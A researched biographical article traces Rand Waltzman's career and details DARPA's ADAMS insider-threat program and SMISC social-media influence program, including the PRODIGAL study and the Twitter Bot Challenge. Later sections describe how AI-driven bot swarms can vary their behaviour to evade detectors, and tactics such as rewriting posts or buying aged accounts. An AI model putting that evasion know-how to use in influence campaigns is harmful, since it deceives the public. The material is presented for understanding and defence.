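# Rand Waltzman: his career from AI research to DARPA and RAND

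## Education and early work in artificial intelligence, 1983 to 2010

Rand Waltzman is an American computer scientist who has worked in artificial intelligence since 1983, in companies, in universities and for the US government. He served twice as a program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, and later worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. During his second period at DARPA, from about 2010, he ran ADAMS, a program on detecting insider threats, and SMISC, a program on influence campaigns in social media.

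Most of the public information about Waltzman's career before 2010 comes from a single text, which appears in three versions. The fullest is *Dr. Rand Waltzman*, from the Potomac Institute, a science policy institute near Washington. Nearly the same sentences appear in NATO Engages' *Rand Waltzman*, written for a conference session on disinformation, and in the Vail Symposium's *Rand Waltzman*, written for a lecture series in Colorado. The wording is so similar that Waltzman probably supplied it himself, so the agreement between the three pages confirms very little. The NATO Engages version omits his first DARPA tour, and the Vail version uses "machine intelligence" where the others use "artificial intelligence". One page lists 35 years of experience and another lists 39, which fits a start in 1983 if the two pages date from about 2018 and 2022.

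The Org's *Rand Waltzman*, an entry in a commercial directory of company staff, lists degrees that these pages omit: a BA in mathematics from the University of California, Los Angeles, an MS in applied mathematics from the University of Washington, and a PhD in computer science from the University of Maryland. Of these, only the doctorate also appears in a university record. The directory is the only source of exact dates for his early jobs, but it lists no posts between June 1991 and June 2015.

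The biographies also list a post at the University of Washington's Applied Physics Laboratory, but they don't date it or describe the work. It comes after Maryland and Teknowledge in their list of his early research posts, which appears to be in reverse order, and he received his master's degree from the same university. The post therefore probably came before 1983, though that is a guess from the order of the list.

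### Teknowledge and knowledge-based systems

Waltzman started at Teknowledge Corporation in 1983, in the middle of a boom. A trade article of about that year, *AI Emerges From the Shadows*, relays a newsletter editor's count of more than 20 new AI companies in two years. Many of them, Teknowledge included, dealt in knowledge-based systems, also called expert systems: programs that draw conclusions by applying explicit facts and rules, usually taken from human experts. A toy system for car repair might hold three rules:

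1. If the engine will not turn over and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and less than a year old, the alternator is not charging it.
3. If the alternator is not charging the battery, inspect the drive belt before replacing any parts.

A mechanic might enter three facts, that the engine will not turn over, the headlights are dim, and the battery is six months old. The first two satisfy rule 1, which adds the fact that the battery is flat. That fact and the battery's age satisfy rule 2, whose conclusion triggers rule 3. The program can also work backward from a possible conclusion. To check whether the alternator is at fault, it finds that rule 2 would settle the question and that rule 1 would establish one of rule 2's two conditions, so it asks the mechanic about the headlights. Either way, it can print the rules it used, so an expert can see where a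 wrong answer came from, but it cannot diagnose a fault that no rule covers.

The part of the program that chains the rules together contains nothing about cars, and with different rules it could diagnose infections. In fact, the medical use came first. Researchers at Stanford University had built a medical program called MYCIN, then removed its medical knowledge to get a general-purpose shell, EMYCIN. Teknowledge "was basically the company that commercialized EMYCIN", according to Software Memories' *AI memories*, the recollections of an industry analyst who had helped the company raise money. He remembered strong support from Stanford professors, especially Ed Feigenbaum. He also thought Teknowledge was the most hyped of the expert system companies and did little to overcome the technology's basic difficulties. These are one man's memories, but he had profited from the company's success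 and had no obvious reason to disparage it.

Two of the biographies, from the Potomac Institute and NATO Engages, call Teknowledge "the first commercial Artificial Intelligence company in the world", which is wrong as worded. Inference Corporation, an AI software company in Los Angeles, dates from 1979. That same year, several engineers left SCI, where groups were already building knowledge-based systems, to start an AI research company, according to an interview with the founders published by the Computer History Museum (2020). Their company is arguably a weaker counterexample, since they treated AI as one tool among many and said they had not set out to make money. A stronger one is IntelliGenetics, which came out of the same Stanford research project as Teknowledge, slightly earlier, to sell expert systems for genetic engineering.

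It is more reasonable to make the narrower claim that Teknowledge was the first company devoted to knowledge engineering in general, which means eliciting experts' rules in any field and encoding them in a program. The Vail Symposium version mentions Teknowledge without claiming it was first.

The biographies list no job title, project or leaving date for Waltzman there. If he left before taking up his next post, he stayed for less than three years.

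### Maryland and the first DARPA tour

His next post was at the University of Maryland, where The Org lists him as a faculty research assistant in computer science from September 1985 to May 1989. The University of Maryland's *PhD Alumni* lists his dissertation, "Geometric problem solving by machine visualization", under 1989, with Azriel Rosenfeld as adviser. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Rand Waltzman* gives the same year and adviser. The IT History Society's *Azriel Rosenfeld* (2015) describes Rosenfeld as the director of the university's Center for Automation Research and a leading figure in computer image analysis. His other doctoral students of those years wrote on matching images and recognizing three-dimensional objects. Waltzman's title combines image analysis with problem solving, an older subject in AI, and suggests a program that solves a geometry problem using an internal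 picture of it. The title alone is not enough to confirm this, or to show what method he used or how well it worked.

According to the directory, he went to DARPA in June 1989, the month after he left Maryland, and stayed until June 1991. The Potomac Institute version describes his work there as "focusing on Artificial Intelligence and Image Understanding".

DARPA funds research that others carry out. In an account of its machine intelligence program, the agency said its role was to "fund and coordinate research in industrial, university, and government facilities". A DARPA program manager conceives a research program, wins the agency's backing for it and then typically issues a broad agency announcement (BAA), which describes a research problem and publicly invites proposals. The manager chooses among the universities and companies that apply, oversees the funded work, and leaves after a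 limited term. The teams therefore get credit for the algorithms and results, while the manager is responsible for choosing the problem, the teams and the tests they have to pass.

The Image Understanding Workshop's *IUW Program* (1994) shows part of the job a few years after Waltzman's tour. About 220 people attended the workshop at a hotel in Monterey, California. Oscar Firschein, by then the program manager, made opening comments and chaired a session on benchmarks for measuring progress in vision. The leaders of the funded teams then reported on their work.

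In AI research, image understanding meant getting a computer to turn a picture into a description of the scene. It was one strand of Strategic Computing, a DARPA program to develop machine intelligence that Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, dates from 1983 to 1993. Waltzman arrived late in the program. Roland ends one chapter at 1989 and calls the next "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing". Image understanding was still far from solved, and Baker (1993), in *Building and Using Scene Repesentations In Image Understanding*, thought vision might be the hardest part of AI, harder than language or planning.

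*An Image Understanding Environment for DARPA Supported Research and Applications*, a DARPA-funded design report by Levitt, Barclay and colleagues (1991), shows how people approached image understanding at the time. One of its examples is an X-ray of a hand. Image processing routines first find evidence in the pixels, such as edges and patches of similar brightness. Other routines measure each patch's area, length and boundary curvature. Separately, the developer builds geometric models of the bones, including the range of sizes found in the population and the ways one bone constrains the position of the next. The program then tries to fit the models to the patches, and an inference step weighs the competing matches.

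For the hand X-rays, the team used a Bayesian network in that last step, a structure that adjusts the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. As an alternative, they described a set of rules of the basic form "If you see X, then do Y", which would have been familiar to anyone who had worked at Teknowledge. Their other main application was terrain analysis, which meant extracting landscape features from imagery, and the Army's topographic center monitored the contract. Hardware was a constraint, because the basic machine was a Sun workstation with at least 12 megabytes of memory and the images from a single medical exam could run to 100 megabytes.

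Laboratories were doing this work on different software packages, which made it hard to pass an algorithm to another group or a military user. DARPA had tried to address this before: SRI International's *The DARPA / DMA Image Understanding Testbed Programmer’s Manual* (1984) describes a shared system for handing research results to the Defense Mapping Agency. The new attempt was the Image Understanding Environment. Mundy's *The Image Understanding Environment Program* (1992) presented it as a five-year program to build common software for the whole field.

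The only visible trace of Waltzman's first tour comes from this project. The reference list of Levitt and colleagues includes unpublished notes by "Waltzman" from a requirements meeting for the environment, held at the Hughes AI Laboratory in Malibu, California, in May 1990, the month a design committee began its preliminary work. In discussing what such software should do well, Levitt and colleagues cite these notes and four earlier works and list nine goals. They consider five of the goals (available algorithms, fast execution, interoperability, verifiability and portability) most important for moving well-understood methods into robust applications, which was the purpose of their own environment. They consider the other four, including extensibility and quick coding, more important to researchers trying out new ideas.

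The entry gives a surname without an affiliation, but its date falls eleven months into the tour that The Org lists, and its subject is the one the biographies name. It is good evidence that Waltzman helped plan the environment, but it does not establish that he started or ran the project. Lawton, Gardner and colleagues (1998) name Firschein as the program manager in *Prototyping the DARPA Image Understanding Environment and Tools to Facilitate Its Use*, a report on work done in 1992 and 1993.

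Others therefore dealt with the environment's later troubles. A technical committee designed it and a company, Amerinex AI, wrote the code. Around 1996 the chairs of its two committees reviewed the project, and in *Planning for the Future of the IUE*, Mundy and Grimson reported that experienced programmers who tried the software were mostly frustrated by how slowly it compiled, loaded and ran. The United States, unlike Britain, had no funded plan for adopting it. According to VisionBib's *The Image Understanding Environment*, developers drew on the environment and a related system for VXL, an open-source set of vision libraries intended to be light and fast.

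### Stockholm and Lockheed Martin

According to his biographies, Waltzman was an associate professor of computer science at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm after his first DARPA tour. He taught and did research there on digital entertainment, automated reasoning and decision support, and the detection of cyber threats. The biographies give no dates for the fifteen years after June 1991, and they don't say when the professorship began or ended. He may have moved to Sweden directly from DARPA, or he may have held another job in between that no version of the biography mentions.

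The web page for his course *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Entertainment*, Waltzman (2006), shows that he was teaching there in the fall of 2006. It names him as the instructor but doesn't give his rank. The course began with the history of AI and formal ways of describing games. It then covered search, in which a program looks ahead through possible moves, with examples including the chess machine Deep Blue and the checkers program Chinook. Readings for a unit on rule-based programming included a collection on expert systems, the technology he had worked with at Teknowledge more than twenty years earlier, and a paper on running a small rule engine inside mobile games. The last unit covered artificial emotions, with readings on how simulated feelings can shape a character's behavior.

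The unit on "entertainment agents" is notable because within a few years he was at DARPA, funding research on automated accounts that pass for people on social media. Students read about ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 conversation program, an automated game show host, and Julia, a program that talked with people in an online world. The page documents his teaching rather than any original research. He cheerfully told students that he had taken the lecture material from open sources without credit and would add a reference for anyone who asked.

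From KTH he went to Lockheed Martin Advanced Technology Laboratories, a research arm of the defense company, as chief scientist of its Applied Sciences Laboratory. According to the biographies, this laboratory specialized in advanced software techniques and the computational physics of materials, which are very different from games and expert systems. The biographies don't describe his own work there. Lockheed Martin's *Advanced Technology Laboratories* lists autonomy, robotics and AI among the parent organization's current fields, but gives little information about the years he worked there.

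The dates of his time at Lockheed Martin are also missing, but the jobs before and after it narrow them down. He was still teaching in Stockholm in the fall of 2006. His second DARPA tour lasted five years, and The Org lists him at the Software Engineering Institute from June 2015, which puts his return to DARPA at about 2010. Unless he held two posts at once, he spent at most three or four years at Lockheed Martin before joining DARPA's Information Innovation Office, which handles computing and information research.

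## Detecting insider threats: the ADAMS program at DARPA

Waltzman was back at DARPA by October 22, 2010, when the agency published a broad agency announcement for a program on insider threats. DARPA's *Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS)* (2010) names him as program manager and technical contact. It defines an insider threat as a malevolent, or possibly inadvertent, action by someone already trusted with access to sensitive information. DARPA was most interested in people who had started out loyal, and wanted to detect the change before or shortly after they turned.

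In a November 2011 talk, Waltzman used the case of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off for two decades before his arrest in 2001, to explain why insider threats are hard to detect. The signs look obvious once investigators know that someone is a spy, but beforehand each sign is weak and they are scattered among the records of innocent people.

The announcement's example was Fort Hood, the Texas base where an Army psychiatrist, Major Nidal Hasan, killed 13 people in November 2009. To show how much data a search for warning signs would involve, DARPA described the base's messages as a graph in which each node is a person and each link is an email or text message. It estimated that monitoring the base's roughly 65,000 personnel for a year would produce about 4.68 billion links between 14.95 million nodes. That is about 200 messages a day for each person monitored. DARPA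 called the estimate a lower bound because it covered only some of the data. According to the announcement, no established technique could find anomalies in that much data without too many false alarms.

### What DARPA asked for

The announcement called for software that would find anomalies in the structure of the data, use background information to discard the harmless ones, rank the rest with reasons, and learn from analysts' criticism of the ranking. Suppose an accountant starts emailing a dozen engineers. The change in her contacts is a structural anomaly. If project records show that she has just joined the engineers' team, the software should move her down the list. If the software finds no explanation, she should stay near the top with the reason attached. An analyst who then finds an innocent explanation can enter it, and the software adjusts its later rankings.

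DARPA also sought organizations that could supply real data containing misconduct staged by a red team, a group of testers who imitate attackers. Developers could use synthetic data during development, but DARPA would not accept it as a substitute for real data.

The announcement includes an example of how to measure success. It assumes a population of 50,000 in which 0.1% of users are malicious and a fifth of those are active on any day, which makes ten active cases. If one alert in 200 is genuine and the software catches all ten, it produces 2,000 alerts a day. An analyst who spends five minutes on each can review about 60 a day, so the organization needs 33 analysts. If one alert in 100 is genuine, it needs about half as many. DARPA suggested these two rates as possible targets for the first and second years and left the final measures to the teams and the counterintelligence specialists.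 Even the second-year target would allow 99% of alerts to be false, but the targets show that Waltzman's program treated analysts' time as the scarce resource.

The program's announcement estimated a budget of $35 million for an initial stage of about two years, with later stages to follow under separate announcements. That figure is often given as the budget for the whole program, but it is not a record of what DARPA eventually spent. Georgia Tech announced in November 2011 that it was working on a two-year, $9 million project under the program, led by the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), with Oregon State University, the University of Massachusetts and Carnegie Mellon University. The team called its system PRODIGAL. DARPA had planned to start the program in March 2011, but Defense One's *DARPA program seeks early detection of insider threats* (2011) dates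 the launch to that summer and the first demonstration to October. DARPA's *Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales* now lists the program as complete.

### The PRODIGAL study

The PRODIGAL team tested its software on the computer records of about 5,500 employees of a company it could not name, as Senator, Goldberg and colleagues described in 2013 in *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*. Commercial monitoring software on the employees' computers recorded logins, file use, emails, instant messages, printing and web browsing, about 1,000 actions per person per day. Waltzman was not a co-author of the paper. His program paid for the work and assembled the database, while the team developed the algorithms and produced the results.

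The researchers assumed that all the recorded activity was innocent, because malicious insiders are rare. A separate red team, led by the security group CERT, then added traces of misconduct to the records of selected real employees. It planted activity on 98 user-days (one employee's activity on one day) in September 2012 and 44 in October. In the main scenario, three colleagues conspired by email and instant message to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. The red team revealed whose records it had altered only after the researchers had submitted their results.

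The software turned these records into a ranked list in several steps. Suppose an engineer copies 60 files to a removable drive on a Tuesday:

1. The software computes features, which are numbers that summarize the day. Here they would include the count of files copied to removable drives and their share of all her file activity. The team defined more than 100 features.
2. It compares each number with a baseline, such as her own other days, everyone else on that Tuesday, or her work group. Sixty files may be extraordinary for her but normal for a group that is backing up a project.
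3. A detection algorithm combines the features into a single anomaly score for the day.
4. The software sorts all the user-days by score, and analysts start at the top.

The team tried many algorithms for the third step. One of the best, relational pseudo-anomaly detection (RPAD), makes fake user-days by drawing each feature's value separately from the real data, so the individual values are realistic but their combination often isn't. RPAD then learns to tell real days from fake ones and gives a high score to real days that resemble the fakes. Combinations mattered so much that RPAD's performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed 29 features that varied little and looked uninformative.

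Senator and colleagues measured performance partly by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the software ranks a randomly chosen planted user-day above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. RPAD reached 0.979 on the October data when it compared each employee's day with that employee's other days.

Even with an AUC of 0.979, an average of 2.1% of ordinary user-days rank above a planted one. In a month of 22 working days, 5,500 employees produce about 120,000 user-days, so about 2,500 ordinary ones would rank higher. An analyst who can check 50 cases needs to know what is in the top 50.

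Lift answers that question. It is the share of true cases in the selected part of the list divided by their share in the whole data set. The team reported a lift of 65 for the top 50 user-days. Planted activity made up about 0.08% of all user-days, so:

- By chance, 50 user-days would contain 50 × 0.0008 = 0.04 true cases.
- With a lift of 65, the share of true cases rises to 65 × 0.08% = 5.2%.
- The top 50 would then contain 50 × 0.052 = 2.6 true cases, or two or three.

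This calculation uses an average rate over the whole test, and the rate differed between the two months, but the team's own counts are close to its result. RPAD, with the same comparison, placed two planted user-days in its top 50 in each month. A detector designed to find the leader of a group of thieves did better, placing nine there in September and six in October, even though its AUC was about 0.8. It ranked some planted days very high and was no better than chance on others. Of the 48 results in the team's summary table, 40 had no hits at the strictest cutoff, which was 50 user-days or, for methods that ranked whole months, five user-months.

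An analyst with the best of these lists would still spend most of the day on innocent people, though far less of it than with a random list. The 5% is well above the 1% in DARPA's example, but DARPA assumed in that example that the software would catch everyone. RPAD's top 50 for September held only two of the 98 planted days. Its top 5,000 held 72, but at DARPA's rate of 60 reviews a day, one analyst would need 83 working days to review them. The researchers pointed out, however, that an analyst may need only one good lead, since following a suspect's contacts could expose the other conspirators.

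The study was also limited because the insiders were simulated, all the records came from one company, and the red team chose how often misconduct occurred. If real misconduct were ten times rarer and the lift stayed at 65, only about one top-50 list in four would contain a true case. The results also depended on what the red team had planted. A detector based on web activity did badly because the scenarios involved little web activity. The researchers described the system as "not yet ready for deployment".

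A later paper, *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, addressed the problem that nobody knows in advance which detector will suit the next insider. The team combined many detectors and tested them on 16 months of data with planted scenarios. The combination came within five percent of the best individual detectors, which the team could identify only afterward. According to the paper, the prototype was being transferred to operational users, but this does not show that it caught a real insider.

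### The privacy objection

Criticism began within days of the announcement. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that ADAMS would spy on everyone in case someone did something wrong. In *The Software That Stares at Goats?* (2010), he compared it to Total Information Awareness, an earlier DARPA project to search huge collections of personal data for terrorists, which Congress had shut down. He also objected that DARPA, although it said it would accept limits on researchers' access, had written "the fewer and milder restrictions on data access, the better".

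Stanley expected the monitoring to spread to other workplaces and to lesser offenses, such as adultery, which can lead to a court-martial. He also argued that the program would fail because mass shootings are too rare and too different from one another for software to learn a pattern that predicts them.

The PRODIGAL results partly answer that last argument. Most of the algorithms learned what normal behavior looked like, so they did not need examples of past attacks, and they found some of the planted thefts. But the incidents planted in the 2012 tests were thefts of intellectual property and attempts to evade the monitoring software. None involved a soldier becoming violent, so the tests provide no evidence that ADAMS could have picked out Hasan, whose case DARPA used to introduce the program.

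ADAMS was also meant to consider people's mental state. DARPA's announcement opens with the example of a soldier in good mental health becoming "homicidal or suicidal". The PRODIGAL team's list of threat types includes a "Rager", whom the software would recognize partly by the sentiment of his emails, and the team intended to add more analysis of message content. Judging mental state this way is more intrusive than counting copied files, and a false alarm could mark an employee as unstable because of a bad week.

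David Bader of Georgia Tech, one of the project's leaders, said the system would run only on sensitive internal networks, where users had agreed to monitoring as part of their security clearance (McCaney, 2011, *System would monitor feds for signs they're 'breaking bad'*). For the 2013 study, the team replaced user identities with coded values and kept the data in a closed test facility.

These safeguards address the fear that the government would read everyone's email, but they protect the employees less well. Someone who needs a clearance to keep a job can't easily refuse, and coded identities help only during research, because a working system has to identify people for the analyst to investigate. The security consultant Anthony Howard also warned in Brandon (2011), *Could the U.S. Government Start Reading Your Emails?*, that people could mishandle the data, and said that no public evidence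 showed that such technology prevented attacks.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Privacy still limits this research. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) cites it as a reason real data may stay unpublished, and instead uses artificial logs written by a language model. The most widely used test data, simulated office records from CERT, are also artificial and may make detectors look better than they are. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, cites a comparison in which existing methods had an average F1 score of 0.99 on the CERT data and 0.83 on a newer simulation with more varied attacks. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of alerts that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

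Flynt also tested ten language models on 51 days of simulated company records that included three problem employees. Among models with equally accurate final verdicts, some raised about a hundred times as many false alarms as others during the first sorting.

*LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, August 2026) describes a system designed to reduce false alarms by using two language models. The first summarizes short stretches of a user's activity as a set of risk indicators, and the second judges the sequence. On CERT data, the best version improved the F1 score by 11.4 percentage points over an earlier system that had caught every threat but raised many false alarms.

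However, 46% of the activity they tested was malicious, because they sampled around the attacks to save computation. They acknowledge that their scores don't reflect the true base rate. On a sample like theirs, a detector that caught 90% of malicious activity and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless activity would be correct in about 94% of its alerts. At the 0.08% rate of the PRODIGAL study, it would be correct in about 1.4%.

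## Studying influence on social media: the SMISC program at DARPA

Nine months after announcing ADAMS, DARPA published another call for proposals with Waltzman as its technical contact, this time on influence campaigns in social media. DARPA's *Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC)* (2011) came out on July 14, a few months after the Arab uprisings, which *Pentagon looks to social media as new battlefield* (2011) described as "driven by Twitter and Facebook". The agency wanted a "new science of social networks" and software based on it, with four goals:

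1. Detect and track the spread of ideas, including deliberate deception and misinformation.
2. Recognize organized persuasion campaigns across different sites and communities.
3. Identify who is taking part in a campaign and what they intend, and measure its effects.
4. Answer an adversary's campaign with counter-messages.

DARPA explained the need for SMISC with a story about a rumor. Social media users were passing around the supposed location of a person, and some were calling for a crowd to storm it. Officials noticed and sent out messages that dispelled the rumor, and the attack never took place. DARPA didn't identify the person, the place or the date, so the story can't be checked. The agency was concerned that the officials had noticed the danger by chance, and it wanted software to replace "luck and unsophisticated manual methods".

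SMISC had three technical areas. Several teams would write the algorithms and develop ways to measure whether an influence campaign worked. One contractor would build a closed environment for experiments, such as a private social network of 2,000 to 5,000 volunteers or an online role-playing game with consenting players. Another would run the tests, using a red team, as in ADAMS, to conduct influence campaigns inside that environment.

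DARPA planned to spend $42 million from the defense budget's basic research funds over about three years. In *The Story Behind the DARPA Social Media in Strategic Communication (SMISC) Program*, a retrospective written almost six years after the call, Waltzman put the total at about $50 million by the time the program ended in 2015. He counted more than 200 published papers and gave the researchers the "real credit" for the results.

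### A study of strangers on Twitter

Scripps News' *DARPA Funds Wide-Ranging Social Media Analysis, Says Report* reports, citing The Guardian, that $8.9 million went through IBM to various research groups and $9.6 million to universities, for studies of Facebook, Twitter, Pinterest, Reddit and Kickstarter. One project built a fictitious social network called "FaceFriend" for its participants.

A study by a Utah State University researcher and four IBM colleagues shows how far some of this work went beyond observation. Lee, Mahmud and colleagues (2014), in *Who Will Retweet This?*, wanted to predict which strangers would pass on a message if someone asked them to. Common Dreams (2014) names it among the military-funded studies. In June 2012 the researchers set up 17 Twitter accounts, from which their software sent one request each to 3,761 people:

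- Nine accounts, all called "Public Safety News", asked people in the San Francisco Bay Area to retweet local safety news. Of 1,902 people, 52 did so, or just under 3%.
- Eight accounts asked people who had tweeted about bird flu to retweet news about it. Of 1,859 people, 155 did so, or about 8%.

The researchers then described each person by their profile, activity, past retweeting and usual posting hours, and by personality traits estimated from the words in their tweets. They trained a program on two thirds of the cases to find which of these features went with retweeting, then tested it on the rest. They reported that choosing recipients this way produced a significantly higher retweeting rate than two simpler methods, including in live trials.

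Lee and colleagues presented the method as a way to spread emergency alerts, but it doesn't require the message to be an alert, or to be true. The accounts were deceptive and behaved much like those that other SMISC teams were trying to detect. Each had 19 followers, all created by the researchers, and sent only a few messages an hour to give "a reasonable pretense of human behavior".

### The Twitter Bot Challenge

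The program's best-documented test was a four-week competition in February and March 2015 to find influence bots, automated accounts built to shift opinion on a topic. *The DARPA Twitter Bot Challenge* (Subrahmanian, Azaria and colleagues, 2016) describes the contest and the methods of the three best teams. Members of those teams wrote the paper, and Subrahmanian was a founder of the winning company, Sentimetrix. Waltzman was not an author.

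The bots came from a separate contest in the fall of 2014, in which teams released bots on Twitter to argue against anti-vaccine activists. The company Pacific Social had recorded the activity and knew which accounts were bots. For DARPA's challenge, it replayed the recording through a simulated version of Twitter. The data covered 7,038 accounts and about 4.1 million tweets, with partly redacted profiles and weekly snapshots of who followed whom. Thirty-nine of the accounts were bots with a pro-vaccination message, but the competitors didn't know how many there were. They also had to exclude spam bots, bots on other topics and anti-vaccine bots.

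Six teams took part, all funded by SMISC. Teams submitted their guesses to a web server, which immediately showed whether each was right. They earned one point for each correct guess and lost a quarter of a point for each wrong one. A team that found every bot also received one point for each day left in the contest.

| Team | Bots found | Wrong guesses | Days left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
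| Sentimetrix | 39 | 1 | 12 | 50.75 |
| University of Southern California (USC) | 39 | 0 | 6 | 45 |
| Indiana University, with Michigan | 39 | 7 | 6 | 43.25 |
| IBM | 39 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Boston Fusion | 39 | 9 | 5 | 41.75 |
| Georgia Tech | 38 | 56 | none | 24 |

Sentimetrix found its last bot on day 16 of 28, so its score was 39 − 0.25 + 12 = 50.75. USC made no mistakes but needed six more days, so its score was 39 + 6 = 45. Without the bonus, USC would have won 39 to 38.75.

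The rules strongly favored speed because DARPA had reason to think that exposing a campaign late does little good. Finishing a day earlier made up for four wrong guesses, and teams stood to gain by guessing whenever they thought they had more than a one-in-five chance of being right. But a platform that suspended accounts on those odds could suspend four real people for every bot.

### From four bots to 39

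A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, needs labeled examples, and at the start nobody had any from this campaign. Some teams had learned which features to look for from data on bots in earlier studies, including one of the 2014 Indian election. That data wasn't enough to train a classifier to identify the bots in this campaign, so the teams began the search partly by hand.

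Sentimetrix's analysts inspected suspicious accounts and found four bots. Some of the clues that the teams used were simple:

- a profile photo taken from a stock image library
- a photo that didn't fit the name, such as an older bearded man on an account called MaryJones17
- a posting session that went on for a day without a break
- tweets that resembled the output of ELIZA, the conversation program from Waltzman's Stockholm course

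The company then looked for accounts that resembled or were connected to those four. It reasoned that a bot developer writes a program and varies a few settings to produce many accounts. These accounts therefore have features in common, and they often follow one another to look popular. Sentimetrix used a clustering algorithm to group the accounts by similarity, studied the groups and networks around the known bots, and found 25 more.

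With 29 confirmed bots, it finally had enough examples to train a classifier. It used a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two sets of labeled cases, to identify the remaining ten.

USC also started with four bots, but found them by combining manual inspection with a search for accounts whose features were unlike those of most users. It then used network analysis and clustering to find another 21. Indiana compared accounts with known bots and ran several classifiers at once. After each guess, its software gave more weight to the classifiers that had been right.

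All three teams concluded that machine learning was not enough by itself, mainly because training data was scarce. Subrahmanian and colleagues also expected bot makers to keep changing their methods, which would make old examples less useful. They recommended software that shows an analyst why an account looks suspicious and learns from the analyst's answer, which is close to what Waltzman had asked for in ADAMS.

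### Live platforms and newer bots

The contest was easier than finding bots on a live platform. The competitors knew that a campaign existed, what it was about and which side it took, and they received a list of vaccine-related hashtags. The server confirmed every correct guess, so they knew the labels they used for clustering and training were correct. An investigator on a live platform rarely gets such confirmation. The account activity was also recorded in advance, so no operator could change tactics after a team exposed a bot.

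The bots had little variety either. Indiana's measurements showed two distinct types, one for each of the two teams that had designed them. Subrahmanian and colleagues believed that their methods would also work against campaigns run by people, but the challenge didn't test that. Adams (2017), in *AI-Powered Social Bots*, thought the challenge had laid the groundwork for later evaluations, and that they should include much more sophisticated bots working across several platforms.

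Language models have since weakened the assumption that one operator's bots look alike. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that detectors generally look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent. AI-controlled accounts can avoid this similarity by varying their slang, pictures and posting times while still working toward a common goal. Filippo Menczer, a co-author, had been on the Indiana team in 2015. The paper's warning was partly a forecast. In October 2026, Schroeder and Badji's *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

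Detectors have had mixed results on bots driven by language models. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on a set of real Twitter accounts and a simulated set. One existing detector fell from 97% accuracy on the real accounts to 66% on the simulated ones, while another stayed at about 97%. The paper's own system, which combines profile information, posting behavior and signs of machine-written text, scored 98.5% on the real accounts and 97.5% on the simulated ones.

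The test data make these figures less reassuring. On the simulated set, profile information alone gave 99% accuracy, better than the full system, while posting behavior alone gave 55%. The detector may have partly learned how the simulation's designers filled in profiles. In the set of real accounts, half were bots, and the published results imply that the system wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the humans. In DARPA's challenge, only 39 of 7,038 accounts were bots. At the same error rates, the system would correctly flag about 38 of them and wrongly flag about 123 humans.

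Profile information can still be useful, because some of it is hard to fake. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, used 2,432 older Twitter accounts to simulate an operator who rewrites bots' posts to look more human. The AUC of a text-based detector fell from 0.84 to 0.79. A detector based on details such as account age and follower counts was essentially unaffected, because rewriting a post doesn't change them. An operator can get around this defense by buying old accounts, though this costs money.

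### Propaganda and privacy

Criticism of SMISC began the day after the call with a Wired article, *Pentagon Wants a Social Media Propaganda Machine* (Rawnsley, 2011). Rawnsley interpreted the program as an attempt to get better at "both detecting and conducting propaganda campaigns". He inferred from the references to military operations that the targets would be foreign, and added that they would have to be, because the Smith-Mundt Act made it illegal to aim propaganda at Americans. Defense One's *DARPA tool would track social media propaganda* (2011) repeated his interpretation.

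Privacy became the main issue in July 2014, when The Guardian reported on the studies DARPA had funded. Facebook had just drawn criticism for an experiment on its users' emotions. According to a summary in The Next Web's *The US military runs studies on Twitter, Facebook and Reddit* (2014), some of the military-funded studies had sent messages to "unwitting participants" to see how they responded.

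DARPA told The Guardian that it supported academic research on social media through "analyses of publicly available discussions". Its program page, *SMISC*, states that researchers had to certify that they had not collected Americans' personal information in violation of privacy law or Defense Department policy. Waltzman later told Magee (2018) that he had run the program "under the shadow" of the canceled Total Information Awareness project.

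In his retrospective, Waltzman wrote that SMISC had supported no classified work and that "everything was completely public and out in the open". He had good grounds for calling the program open, since the call was public from the start, the teams published their methods, and he reprinted the call's goals and list of technologies.

Publishing the research doesn't answer the objection about propaganda, because propagandists can use published methods as well as secret ones. The 2011 call sought tools to "influence events in social media", and the technologies it listed for counter-messaging were "automated content generation, bots in social media, crowd sourcing". DARPA's program page gives a milder description. It says that researchers study automated content, and it presents "truthful information" as the answer to deception. The call's four goals don't require the information to be truthful.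 Rawnsley was therefore right that the program sought to help the military send messages as well as detect them.

"Propaganda machine" still overstates what the program produced. Its best-known result is a bot-detection contest, and none of these press reports describes a campaign that the military ran with SMISC software. In *The U.S. Is Losing the Social Media War*, Waltzman (2015) complained that outdated laws and overcautious lawyers kept the government from using such technology. That complaint supports his critics on one point, since it shows that he wanted the government to use the results in its own influence operations, which he considered self-defense.

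The replies are weakest on consent. DARPA's statement about analyzing public discussions doesn't cover the retweet study, in which researchers used invented accounts to contact thousands of people. Many of them were in California, so the work wasn't confined to foreign audiences either. The likely harm was small, because each person received one message with a link to a real news story. But publishing the results two years later didn't give those people a choice about taking part, and DARPA's plan for the program had called for experiments on volunteers.

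## The Software Engineering Institute, RAND and the case for cognitive security

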